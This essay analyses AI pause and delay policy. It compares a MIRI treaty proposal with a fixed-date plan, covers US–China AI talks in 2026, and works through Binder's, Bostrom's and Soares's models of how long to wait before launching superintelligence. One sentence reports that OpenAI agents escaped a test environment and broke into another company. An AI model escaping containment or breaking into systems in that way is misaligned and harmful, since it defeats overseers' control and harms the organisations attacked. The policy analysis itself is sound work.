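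The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI goes further on chips and research. It limits training runs, bans research into better algorithms, and forbids anyone to keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility. Intelligence agencies and police would find existing chips through supply records, electricity use and whistleblowers, and the coalition would track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would at first have constant physical access. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might let owners use them more freely for permitted work.

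| | Plan A | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Where AI stops | At the level of top human experts, in 2035 | Before AGI that could automate AI research, as soon as governments sign |
| Chips | Both sides declare them, and inspectors count them | Monitored facilities only, above 16 H100s' worth |
| Research | Open to scrutiny | Ban on work that leads towards superintelligence or weakens verification |
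| Restart | 2040 | When superintelligence can be built safely, potentially after decades |

Chips could still pile up under either plan, because neither counting nor tracking them limits their number. The MIRI agreement would make it much harder to use those chips in secret, so its members would have longer to respond to hidden projects than in Gan's example. It would help less if a large power simply left. With a fixed date like Plan A's, everyone knows when the restart will come, whereas under the MIRI agreement somebody must first judge that superintelligence has become safe. The United States and China would be the first members of the agreement's governing council, so in practice they would have to make that judgment together.

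Both plans centre on the United States and China, but a lasting delay also depends on other countries. Scher and colleagues expect that if only those two stopped, the next closest developer would probably reach the present frontier within a couple of years. They propose that the coalition impose export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, place sanctions and visa bans on states that stay outside, and disrupt work on superintelligence if necessary. Unlike a one-year pause, a pause of decades therefore depends on a willingness to coerce third countries.

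The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already impose pacing rules on American companies with almost no preparation. Unless other countries join, such rules would be useful only while the US keeps its lead.

### The US–China dialogue in December 2026

The US and Chinese governments have begun talks on a much smaller agenda. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, each side announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Donald Trump's preferred word for AI, while Beijing calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods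 for testing advanced models before release.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing the Chinese state news agency, reports Xi's public position that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Trump's position is less clear. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that he said both leaders want regulations, but in Shenzhen he said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology.

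None of the announced terms limits training runs, chips or research. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that before even the incident channel can operate, each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former White House security official, said the September results might already be close to the most that the relationship allows. He argued that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. Gan's clock also runs fastest in that situation.

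The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and that their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) see the new American chip restrictions as a strain on that truce. The restrictions lengthen the American lead, so the United States could pause alone for longer, but they also make a joint pause harder to negotiate.

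Supporters of a slowdown still see the dialogue as a start. The Center for American Progress argued before the September meeting that efforts to control AI are short of time more than of chips, energy or money, and that the two governments could create more time. An incident channel would at least build the reporting systems and technical contacts that inspectors would later need, and that an agreement reached quickly after a scare would otherwise lack.

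### What enforcement costs

A delay caused by technical difficulty needs no public enforcement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the deliberate delay they propose would have drawbacks. The world would give up useful AI, the United States would surrender its technological lead, and inspections might leak sensitive information. Industry and financial markets would lose money, and the powers needed for enforcement could help authoritarian governments, although Scher and colleagues think the present course carries more of that danger. They consider these drawbacks worth accepting to avoid even a 10 per cent chance of extinction, but admit that governments don't yet have the will to accept them.

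Inspections also carry military risks. Gan cites work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can expose a country to attack. Inspecting a data centre that serves both a country's army and its AI companies could create this risk. Gan counts only the money spent on monitoring, and any such military risk would shorten the life of his agreement further. Monitoring would probably also become more expensive over time, because better algorithms would force inspectors to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips.

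Badly designed rules could also do harm at home, even if every other country cooperated. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, written by supporters of preparing to pace AI, expresses uncertainty about whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the downsides, because governments can easily regulate counterproductively. The version published by the Institute for Progress therefore recommends that any new measure avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, and avoid creating a regulator likely to be misused.

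### Pauses that do not end

The opposite worry is that a pause might last forever. In a 2023 essay, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that moratoria on technologies tend either to end soon or to become lasting bans. If AGI would cure diseases and end poverty, an accidental permanent ban would be an enormous loss.

Some deliberate pauses have ended within a few years, and others have lasted much longer. The moratorium on recombinant DNA research ended within about a year. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding certain experiments that make dangerous viruses spread more easily, and it resumed funding them in December 2017 under a new review system. In both cases scientists and officials used the pause to write the rules that replaced it. The ban on strep A vaccine trials lasted for decades. The moratorium on commercial whaling took effect in the mid-1980s, and although the International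 Whaling Commission promised to reconsider it by 1990, the moratorium is still in force.

Whaling is an imperfect guide to AI. By the 1980s it was a small industry, few countries gained much from it, and most of the public was happy to see it end. A government that thinks AGI would bring it wealth and military dominance has far stronger reasons to leave an agreement, and Gan's calculation suggests those reasons grow as the pause goes on. A voluntary pause between rivals is therefore more likely to break down early than to become permanent. A pause is more likely to become permanent under an agreement strong enough to coerce those who want to leave, and the MIRI plan needs that kind of agreement in order to last for decades.

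Supporters of a long pause can also answer that later generations could lift a ban, whereas nobody could reverse a loss of control to AI. That is a good reply to the claim that both errors are equally bad, but it assumes that people will still be free to lift the ban. If enforcing the ban took decades of close surveillance, the institutions enforcing it might have their own reasons to keep it in place.

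How long a moratorium lasts depends more on the rule for ending it than on a promise to review it. The whaling moratorium continues unless three quarters of the voting members agree to change it, so a minority can keep it in place. An AI agreement could instead lapse on a set date unless all parties renewed it. Such an agreement would be unlikely to become permanent by accident, but every developer would know the date years in advance and could have chips ready for it.

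## Is a year of extra time worth the same whenever it falls?

Even if governments could delay AI indefinitely, they would have to decide when to stop waiting. Safety research during the delay can make superintelligence less risky, but the world stays exposed to war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that a safe superintelligence might prevent. How long to wait depends on how fast the risk from AI falls, which probably depends on when the delay happens.

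### How long it pays to wait

Binder (2021) proposed a simple timing model, which Bostrom summarises as a trade between the state hazard that builds up during the wait and the one-off risk of the transition to superintelligence. Suppose that catastrophes unrelated to superintelligence strike at a rate b a year, and that launching superintelligence at time t would end in catastrophe with probability p(t). A successful launch ends all these dangers. The chance of coming through safely is then

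survival = e^(−bt) × (1 − p(t))

Let safety research reduce the transition risk at a steady rate s, so that p(t) = p₀ × e^(−st), where p₀ is the risk of launching today. One more year of waiting lowers the transition risk by about s × p. It also costs about b × (1 − p), because a background catastrophe would wipe out a launch that had a 1 − p chance of success. Waiting pays as long as the gain is larger than the cost, and survival is highest when the two are equal:

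s × p = b × (1 − p), so p = b / (b + s)

The time needed to reach that level is

best wait = ln(p₀ × (b + s) / b) / s

If p₀ is 20 per cent, the formulas give:

| Background danger a year (b) | Safety progress (s) | Launch when the risk reaches | Best wait | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.01 | 16.7% | 18 years | 80.3% |
| 0.2% | 0.1 | 2.0% | 23 years | 93.6% |
| 0.2% | 1 | 0.2% | 4.6 years | 98.9% |
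| 1% | 0.01 | 20% | No wait | 80.0% |
| 1% | 0.1 | 9.1% | 7.9 years | 84.0% |
| 1% | 1 | 1.0% | 3.0 years | 96.1% |

A launch today would have an 80 per cent chance of success, so the 18-year wait in the top row gains almost nothing. The 23-year wait gains nearly 14 percentage points, and about four fifths of that comes in the first ten years. A government that could delay for only a decade would still get most of the benefit, as long as the risk falls steadily.

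With a 20 per cent transition risk, waiting is worth starting only if s is more than four times b. Safety research must therefore cut that risk by more than 0.8 per cent a year if b is 0.2 per cent, and by more than 4 per cent a year if b is 1 per cent. A b of 1 per cent is very pessimistic, since it implies a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe within a century, compared with 18 per cent if b is 0.2 per cent.

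In the model, a successful launch removes every other danger. If superintelligence prevented only some of them, launching early would bring less benefit and the best wait would be longer.

### Why the date changes the value

At a rate of s = 0.1, a year of safety research cuts a 20 per cent risk to 18.1 per cent. At s = 1, a year cuts it to 7.4 per cent, the same reduction as ten years at the lower rate. The value of extra time therefore depends heavily on what researchers can do with it.

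Bostrom expects moderate progress on AI safety until AGI exists. Researchers can study weaker systems and develop theory, but they don't know which methods will produce AGI, so they can't test much of their work on the relevant kind of system. Once AGI exists, they can run it under restrictions, look for the ways it fails, and use it to help with safety research. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall" and expects it to fade as researchers solve the easier problems.

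A technical delay adds years before that windfall. If AI is late because it needs more compute, the models available in those years may resemble the eventual AGI, and researchers can learn from each one. If it is late because of a missing insight, researchers may spend those years studying a different kind of system. Companies and governments can impose a deliberate delay after AGI exists, but a cap on training runs that starts today would also add early years.

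Bostrom's multiphase model puts numbers on this. In one of his scenarios AGI is five years away, and the stages reduce an initial 20 per cent risk as follows:

| Stage | Length | Assumed fall in risk a year | Risk at the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | 5 years | 5% | 15.5% |
| First months with AGI | 0.3 years | 70% | 10.8% |
| Next year | 1 year | 25% | 8.1% |
| Following years | 5 years | 5% | 6.3% |
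| After that | No limit | 2% | Falls slowly |

Under the rates Bostrom assumes, the first 1.3 years with AGI reduce the risk by the same proportion as almost 13 years of research before it. He chose these rates to illustrate his argument and does not derive them from data on safety research.

### When only the pause is a choice

Bostrom first fixes the time until AGI and asks how long to wait after AGI arrives before deploying it widely. The table gives his answers for the scenarios in which risk falls 5 per cent a year before AGI. The risks in the top row are for a launch today, so research done before AGI arrives will have lowered them by the time the pause begins.

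| Years until AGI | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 | No pause | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |

A longer technical delay shortens the best pause because less risk is left to remove. It rarely makes a pause unnecessary, because the first months with AGI are so productive.

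Many of the best pause lengths in Bostrom's model are exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, the points at which he assumes that safety progress slows. If the windfall of safety progress lasted three years instead of 1.3, the best pause would often be longer too. The model gives a good reason to end a pause when progress fades, but it can't predict when that will be.

Developers don't have to fix the length of a pause in advance. In another version of his model, Bostrom assumes that nobody knows how risky the finished AGI is, and that researchers test it each time their work has cut its risk by another 20 per cent. A system with a 30 per cent risk has a 30 per cent chance of failing each test. The best policy is to launch quickly if the system keeps passing and to wait longer if it keeps failing.

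In one scenario with AGI five years away, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3.0 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In another where AGI already exists, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent. Bostrom still counts the second result as an improvement, because people get the benefits of the safer systems sooner.

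The length of a deliberate pause can depend on test results, though only if the people in charge are willing to act on bad ones. A technical delay ends when somebody solves the remaining problem, whether or not the tests look good.

### When the arrival of AGI is also a choice

Bostrom then lets the decision-maker bring AGI forward as well as pause afterwards. With a 20 or 50 per cent initial risk and 5 per cent yearly progress before AGI, the best launch date is 1.3 years from now, whether AGI would otherwise have taken 5, 10 or 20 years. The decision-maker builds AGI immediately, then pauses for 1.3 years to benefit from the windfall. With an 80 per cent initial risk, the best launch date is about seven years away in all three cases.

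He sums up the policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It treats most of the years before AGI as an inefficient way to gain safety, even when technical obstacles cause the delay and nobody has to impose it.

Hurrying increases the risk, however. Suppose AGI is 20 years away by default and the initial risk is 20 per cent. If developers take the full 20 years and then pause for 3.6 months, the risk at launch is about 5 per cent. If they build AGI now and pause for 1.3 years, it is about 10.5 per cent. Bostrom's calculation favours building now, even though this roughly doubles the chance that everybody dies, because of whose interests he counts.

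### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist. He puts their risk of death from ordinary illness and ageing at 2.5 per cent a year, which gives them a remaining life expectancy of 40 years. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would reduce everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, raising life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If the only choices were to launch immediately or never, a person who wanted only to live longer would then accept a risk of extinction of up to 97 per cent.

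Bostrom's basic formula for the best wait closely resembles the one above, but it uses people's yearly chance of dying instead of the much smaller chance of extinction. If the initial risk is 20 per cent and falls 10 per cent a year, his best wait is 8.1 months. If only humanity's survival counts and the background risk of extinction is 0.2 per cent a year, the best wait is more than 22 years.

The two aims also conflict when the risk is higher. The next table starts from a 50 per cent risk that falls 5 per cent a year.

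| | Best for the lifespans of people alive now | Best for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before launch | 8.8 years | 50 years |
| Transition risk at launch | 32% | 3.8% |
| Chance that humanity survives | 67% | 87% |
| Average remaining life of people alive now | 774 years | 410 years |

The longer wait halves the average lifespan because more than 70 per cent of the people alive today would die before the launch. It also makes humanity's survival 20 percentage points more likely. Choosing between the shorter and longer waits requires a view about how much people who do not exist yet should count. Better safety research would narrow the gap between them but would not settle that question.

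Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for other work. In a 2003 paper, he argued that even very long delays could be best if they reduced the chance of extinction and future people counted. Governments may already give little weight to people who might live centuries from now, as a defender of the new calculation could reply, but that would not show that they should ignore a much larger chance of extinction.

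The answer also depends on how people value their own future. Starting from a 20 per cent risk that falls 10 per cent a year, Bostrom's best wait rises from 8.1 months to 2.6 years if people discount the future by 3 per cent a year. If life after AGI is also twice as good, the best policy is to launch at once. If, in addition, each extra year of life is worth somewhat less than the one before, the best wait is 1.1 years. Old, sick and poor people have more reason to want an early launch than young people with comfortable lives, so giving priority to the worst off would tend to favour less delay.

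A head of government who expects to be overthrown or attacked might act as if b were 5 per cent a year. In Binder's model, at s = 0.1, that leader would launch once the transition risk fell to 33 per cent, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait until it was about 2 per cent. Publishing a safety technique that cut the risk from 40 to 30 per cent could therefore prompt that leader to launch too early.

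People die from ordinary causes during either kind of delay. Those deaths result from a decision to wait only if the delay is deliberate, because in a technical delay nobody has a working superintelligence to withhold. People who impose a delay therefore need to show that the extra safety justifies those deaths.

### What research achieved before large models

Bostrom assumes that early research is less productive. The AI researcher Nora Belrose offered historical evidence for this in a 2023 argument against a moratorium. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose system to experiment on. They wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran small experiments. Belrose thinks the results were poor at best and may have done harm by spreading misleading ideas. MIRI, which led much of the theoretical work, has said that its programme failed.

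Alignment research sped up once researchers had large language models. They learned to turn a text predictor into a helpful assistant by training it on people's ratings of its answers, and to have models criticise one another's work. Belrose argues that tight feedback matters in any complicated engineering project, because nobody gets such a system right the first time. On this view, a pause would break that feedback by limiting researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, and alignment research would enter a "winter".

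This history counts more heavily against relying on a long technical delay than against a pause with current models. The years before 2020 resemble a technical delay caused by a missing insight, when researchers don't have the kind of system they want to make safe. During a pause today, they would have systems far more capable than GPT-4. Belrose thought GPT-4 was already about as well aligned as it could be, which would leave little to learn from it. It is hard to say the same of the models of 2026, after OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into another company.

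The comparison before and after 2020 is also confounded, because large models and more researchers arrived at about the same time. The alignment field was tiny and had little money in its early years, so it might have achieved little even with better models to study.

### Work that has to happen in order

Soares objects that some alignment research needs many consecutive years of thought, however many people work on it. *how to parallelize inherently serial theory work* lists two of his examples, Einstein's theory of general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. A hundred physicists working for a month probably could not have replaced Einstein's years of work on gravity.

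Soares illustrates the problem with a toy model in which aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years. Researchers can divide 900 of them into separate five-year projects. The other 100 consist of four lines of work that each take 25 consecutive years. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal, even if doing so helps researchers finish all the divisible work.

He also thinks that the best alignment researchers rarely speed one another up. A talented newcomer tends to start a new line of research rather than finish somebody else's, so a team four times as large would not finish in a quarter of the time.

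The steady fall in risk that Binder and Bostrom assume does not fit this picture. Suppose the transition risk stays at 20 per cent until somebody completes 25 years of consecutive work, then drops to 2 per cent. With a background danger of 0.2 per cent a year, the two assumptions lead to very different results:

| Wait | Survival if risk falls steadily (s = 0.1) | Survival if risk falls only after 25 years |
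|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 10 years | 90.8% | 78.4% |
| 25 years | 93.6% | 93.2% |

If Soares is right, a ten-year delay that ends before the work is finished is worse than no delay, and a one-year pause after AGI arrives is worth almost nothing. A long delay would be very valuable, whether technical or deliberate. The extra years would help whenever they came, as long as somebody had started the right work.

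That condition is hard to meet. Judging by the record Belrose describes, researchers can easily spend years on theory about a kind of AI that nobody then builds. This is more likely when AI is late because of a missing insight. Soares could answer that a 25-year problem would look much the same after ten years whether or not the work was going well. He may be right, but this also makes his view hard to test.

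In an interview mentioned in the forum question *is ai safety research less parallelizable than ai research*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano appears to reject the premise that safety work is harder to divide than other AI research. AI systems might also reduce the time needed for work that has to be done in sequence. An AI working at ten times human speed could finish 25 years of sequential research in two and a half years. Time after AGI exists would then be valuable even on Soares's view, but people would have to trust the AI's work on whether AI can be trusted.

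### Saving the pause for later

Some people who favour slowing down at some point think it would be a mistake to do so now. They see public and political support for a pause as a limited stock, and would rather use it when AI can do much of the safety research itself. One estimate is that a pause then would plausibly be worth ten times as much as one today. People who hold this view think a pause shortly after GPT-4 would have achieved almost nothing useful.

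The earlier argument about rebounds depended on whether a month with strong models was worth more than two months with weaker ones. Bostrom's rates suggest that it is, but they are assumptions. In his scenario, a month just after AGI arrives reduces risk as much as about 23 months before it, and a month in the following year reduces risk as much as five or six months before it. However, these figures describe work on AGI itself, and a month with a model slightly short of AGI could be worth much less.

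Supporters of an earlier pause reply that there could be more than one. A first pause could create institutions and habits that make a second one easier. It could also give developers time to improve AI at subjects where progress is hard to check, such as philosophy and long-term strategy. Training works best with quick, clear feedback, so by default AI may become very good at mathematics and programming long before it can help people decide how to use superintelligence. In that case, a late pause would come when AI was speeding up dangerous work more than the work people needed from it.

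The same history could also make a second pause harder. Bostrom warns that if people stop too early and see no result, they may be less willing to stop later. The company pauses of 2026 are only mild evidence for starting early. OpenAI's September pause improved its defences, but it dealt with a specific security problem that the company could already study.

The value of an extra month also depends on how many months there already are. A commenter on *a note about differential technological development* argues that a key quantity is the time between understanding roughly how AGI will work and reaching strong superintelligence. The commenter guesses that each doubling of that time could be worth 0.5 to 1 per cent of the value of the whole future. On that estimate, going from one year to two would be worth as much as going from ten to twenty, and about seven times as much as going from ten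 to eleven.

A technical delay lengthens this period only if it comes after people know the basic design. If compute is the obstacle, people may know the design for many years before they can build it. If an insight is missing, the extra years come before anyone knows the design, so they are worth little by this measure.

A plan to pause only once AGI exists depends on still being able to pause then. A leading developer may have only months before a rival catches up, and an agreement between rivals can become harder to maintain as their spare compute grows. Extra time may therefore be hardest to get when it is most valuable, so governments have a reason to prepare for a late pause even if they don't want to pause now.

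### Other dangers while the world waits

A flu pandemic or a war between nuclear powers in 2038 would be just as dangerous whether AGI was late because researchers lacked an insight or because a treaty forbade it. A year of waiting therefore carries the same background risk either way. If somebody decides that risk has become too high, they can end a deliberate delay but not one caused by a missing insight.

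Stephen McAleese argued in 2022 that delaying superintelligence tends to reduce total existential risk (the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) if AI accounts for more than half of it, and tends to increase the total if AI accounts for less. This comparison is a useful first check, but it leaves out how fast AI becomes safer. Suppose the AI transition has a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and all other dangers add up to 18 per cent, spread evenly over a century. AI is the larger danger, but waiting still increases the total if safety research lowers the AI risk by only 0.1 percentage points a year, because the other dangers add nearly 0.2 points a year.

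Economic growth is another reason that delay might do more harm than it seems. Leopold Aschenbrenner modelled how growth affects humanity's chances of survival in a 2020 paper, which he later revised with the economist Philip Trammell. In Bostrom's summary of the 2020 version, humanity is in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build technologies that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth can make long-run survival more likely by shortening this period, even if it raises the danger in the near term.

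If AGI would greatly speed up growth, either kind of delay would prolong the period of danger, by an amount that depends on how fast the economy grows without AGI. Present AI models could still contribute to growth during a technical delay or a limited cap on training, but not under a ban on all large models. This conclusion also depends on richer societies choosing to buy more safety, which is plausible for diseases and pollution but less certain for technologies that rival armies want.

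Bostrom expects existential risk from technologies other than AI to rise. If b started at 0.2 per cent a year and doubled every decade, the best wait in the first example would fall from 23 years to about 14. If governments instead made pandemics and war less likely, a long delay would be less risky. Better vaccines and fewer nuclear weapons would therefore also help people who want to delay AI.

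The years around AGI may be unusually dangerous because systems slightly short of AGI could help people make biological weapons or draw great powers into war. Such systems would exist during a late deliberate pause and near the end of a compute-limited delay, but probably not during most of a delay caused by a missing insight. Gan finds that a pause late in takeoff can raise total risk, a result that depends on a similar danger from continuing to run strong models.

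A high background danger does not rule out a late pause if safety progress is fast enough. With background danger b at 5 per cent a year, safety progress s at 1 and a 20 per cent transition risk, the best wait is about 1.4 years. Once s has fallen to 0.05, launching is better than waiting at any transition risk below 50 per cent. In Bostrom's model, if AGI is available now and the initial risk is 20 per cent, doubling the death rate when AGI arrives shortens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.6 months.

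A good chance that medicine will extend lives without AGI would weaken Bostrom's case for hurrying. If people became confident that new treatments would soon cut the rate of age-related decline by 90 per cent, waiting 50 years for a much safer AGI could make sense even for people alive today. Bostrom thinks such treatments are more plausible if AGI is decades away, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are.

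### Pauses that waste the time

All these calculations assume that somebody can choose a date and that the extra years go to safety research. Bostrom warns that both assumptions may fail in a real pause. Governments might write rules that produce paperwork while the dangerous work continues elsewhere. An exemption for national security could move research into the armed forces, where it would be more secret, more focused on weapons and perhaps less careful about alignment. A pause could also cause a recession and make countries more hostile to one another. If campaigners demand a pause and no disaster follows, people may ignore their next warning.

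Bostrom thinks the risks of a pause depend on who stops. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to spend its own lead on safety, because this needs no regulator and the pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. A moratorium by one government could last longer, but it could also outlive its purpose, especially if it came from a mass movement that had made the idea of superintelligence shameful. An international ban would leave nowhere for development to continue, but it would require a stronger system of control. Between close competitors, he sees more promise in a short agreement to suspend large training runs, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

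The timing formulas also assume that people who plan to launch in ten years will still want to launch then. Bostrom compares people who keep postponing to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but always prefers to wait another minute. Launch can also be postponed repeatedly without anyone being inconsistent. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may reasonably prefer to wait a few more decades for its own sake. Competition would normally prevent this, so the danger is greatest when one country dominates or a single international body controls the date.
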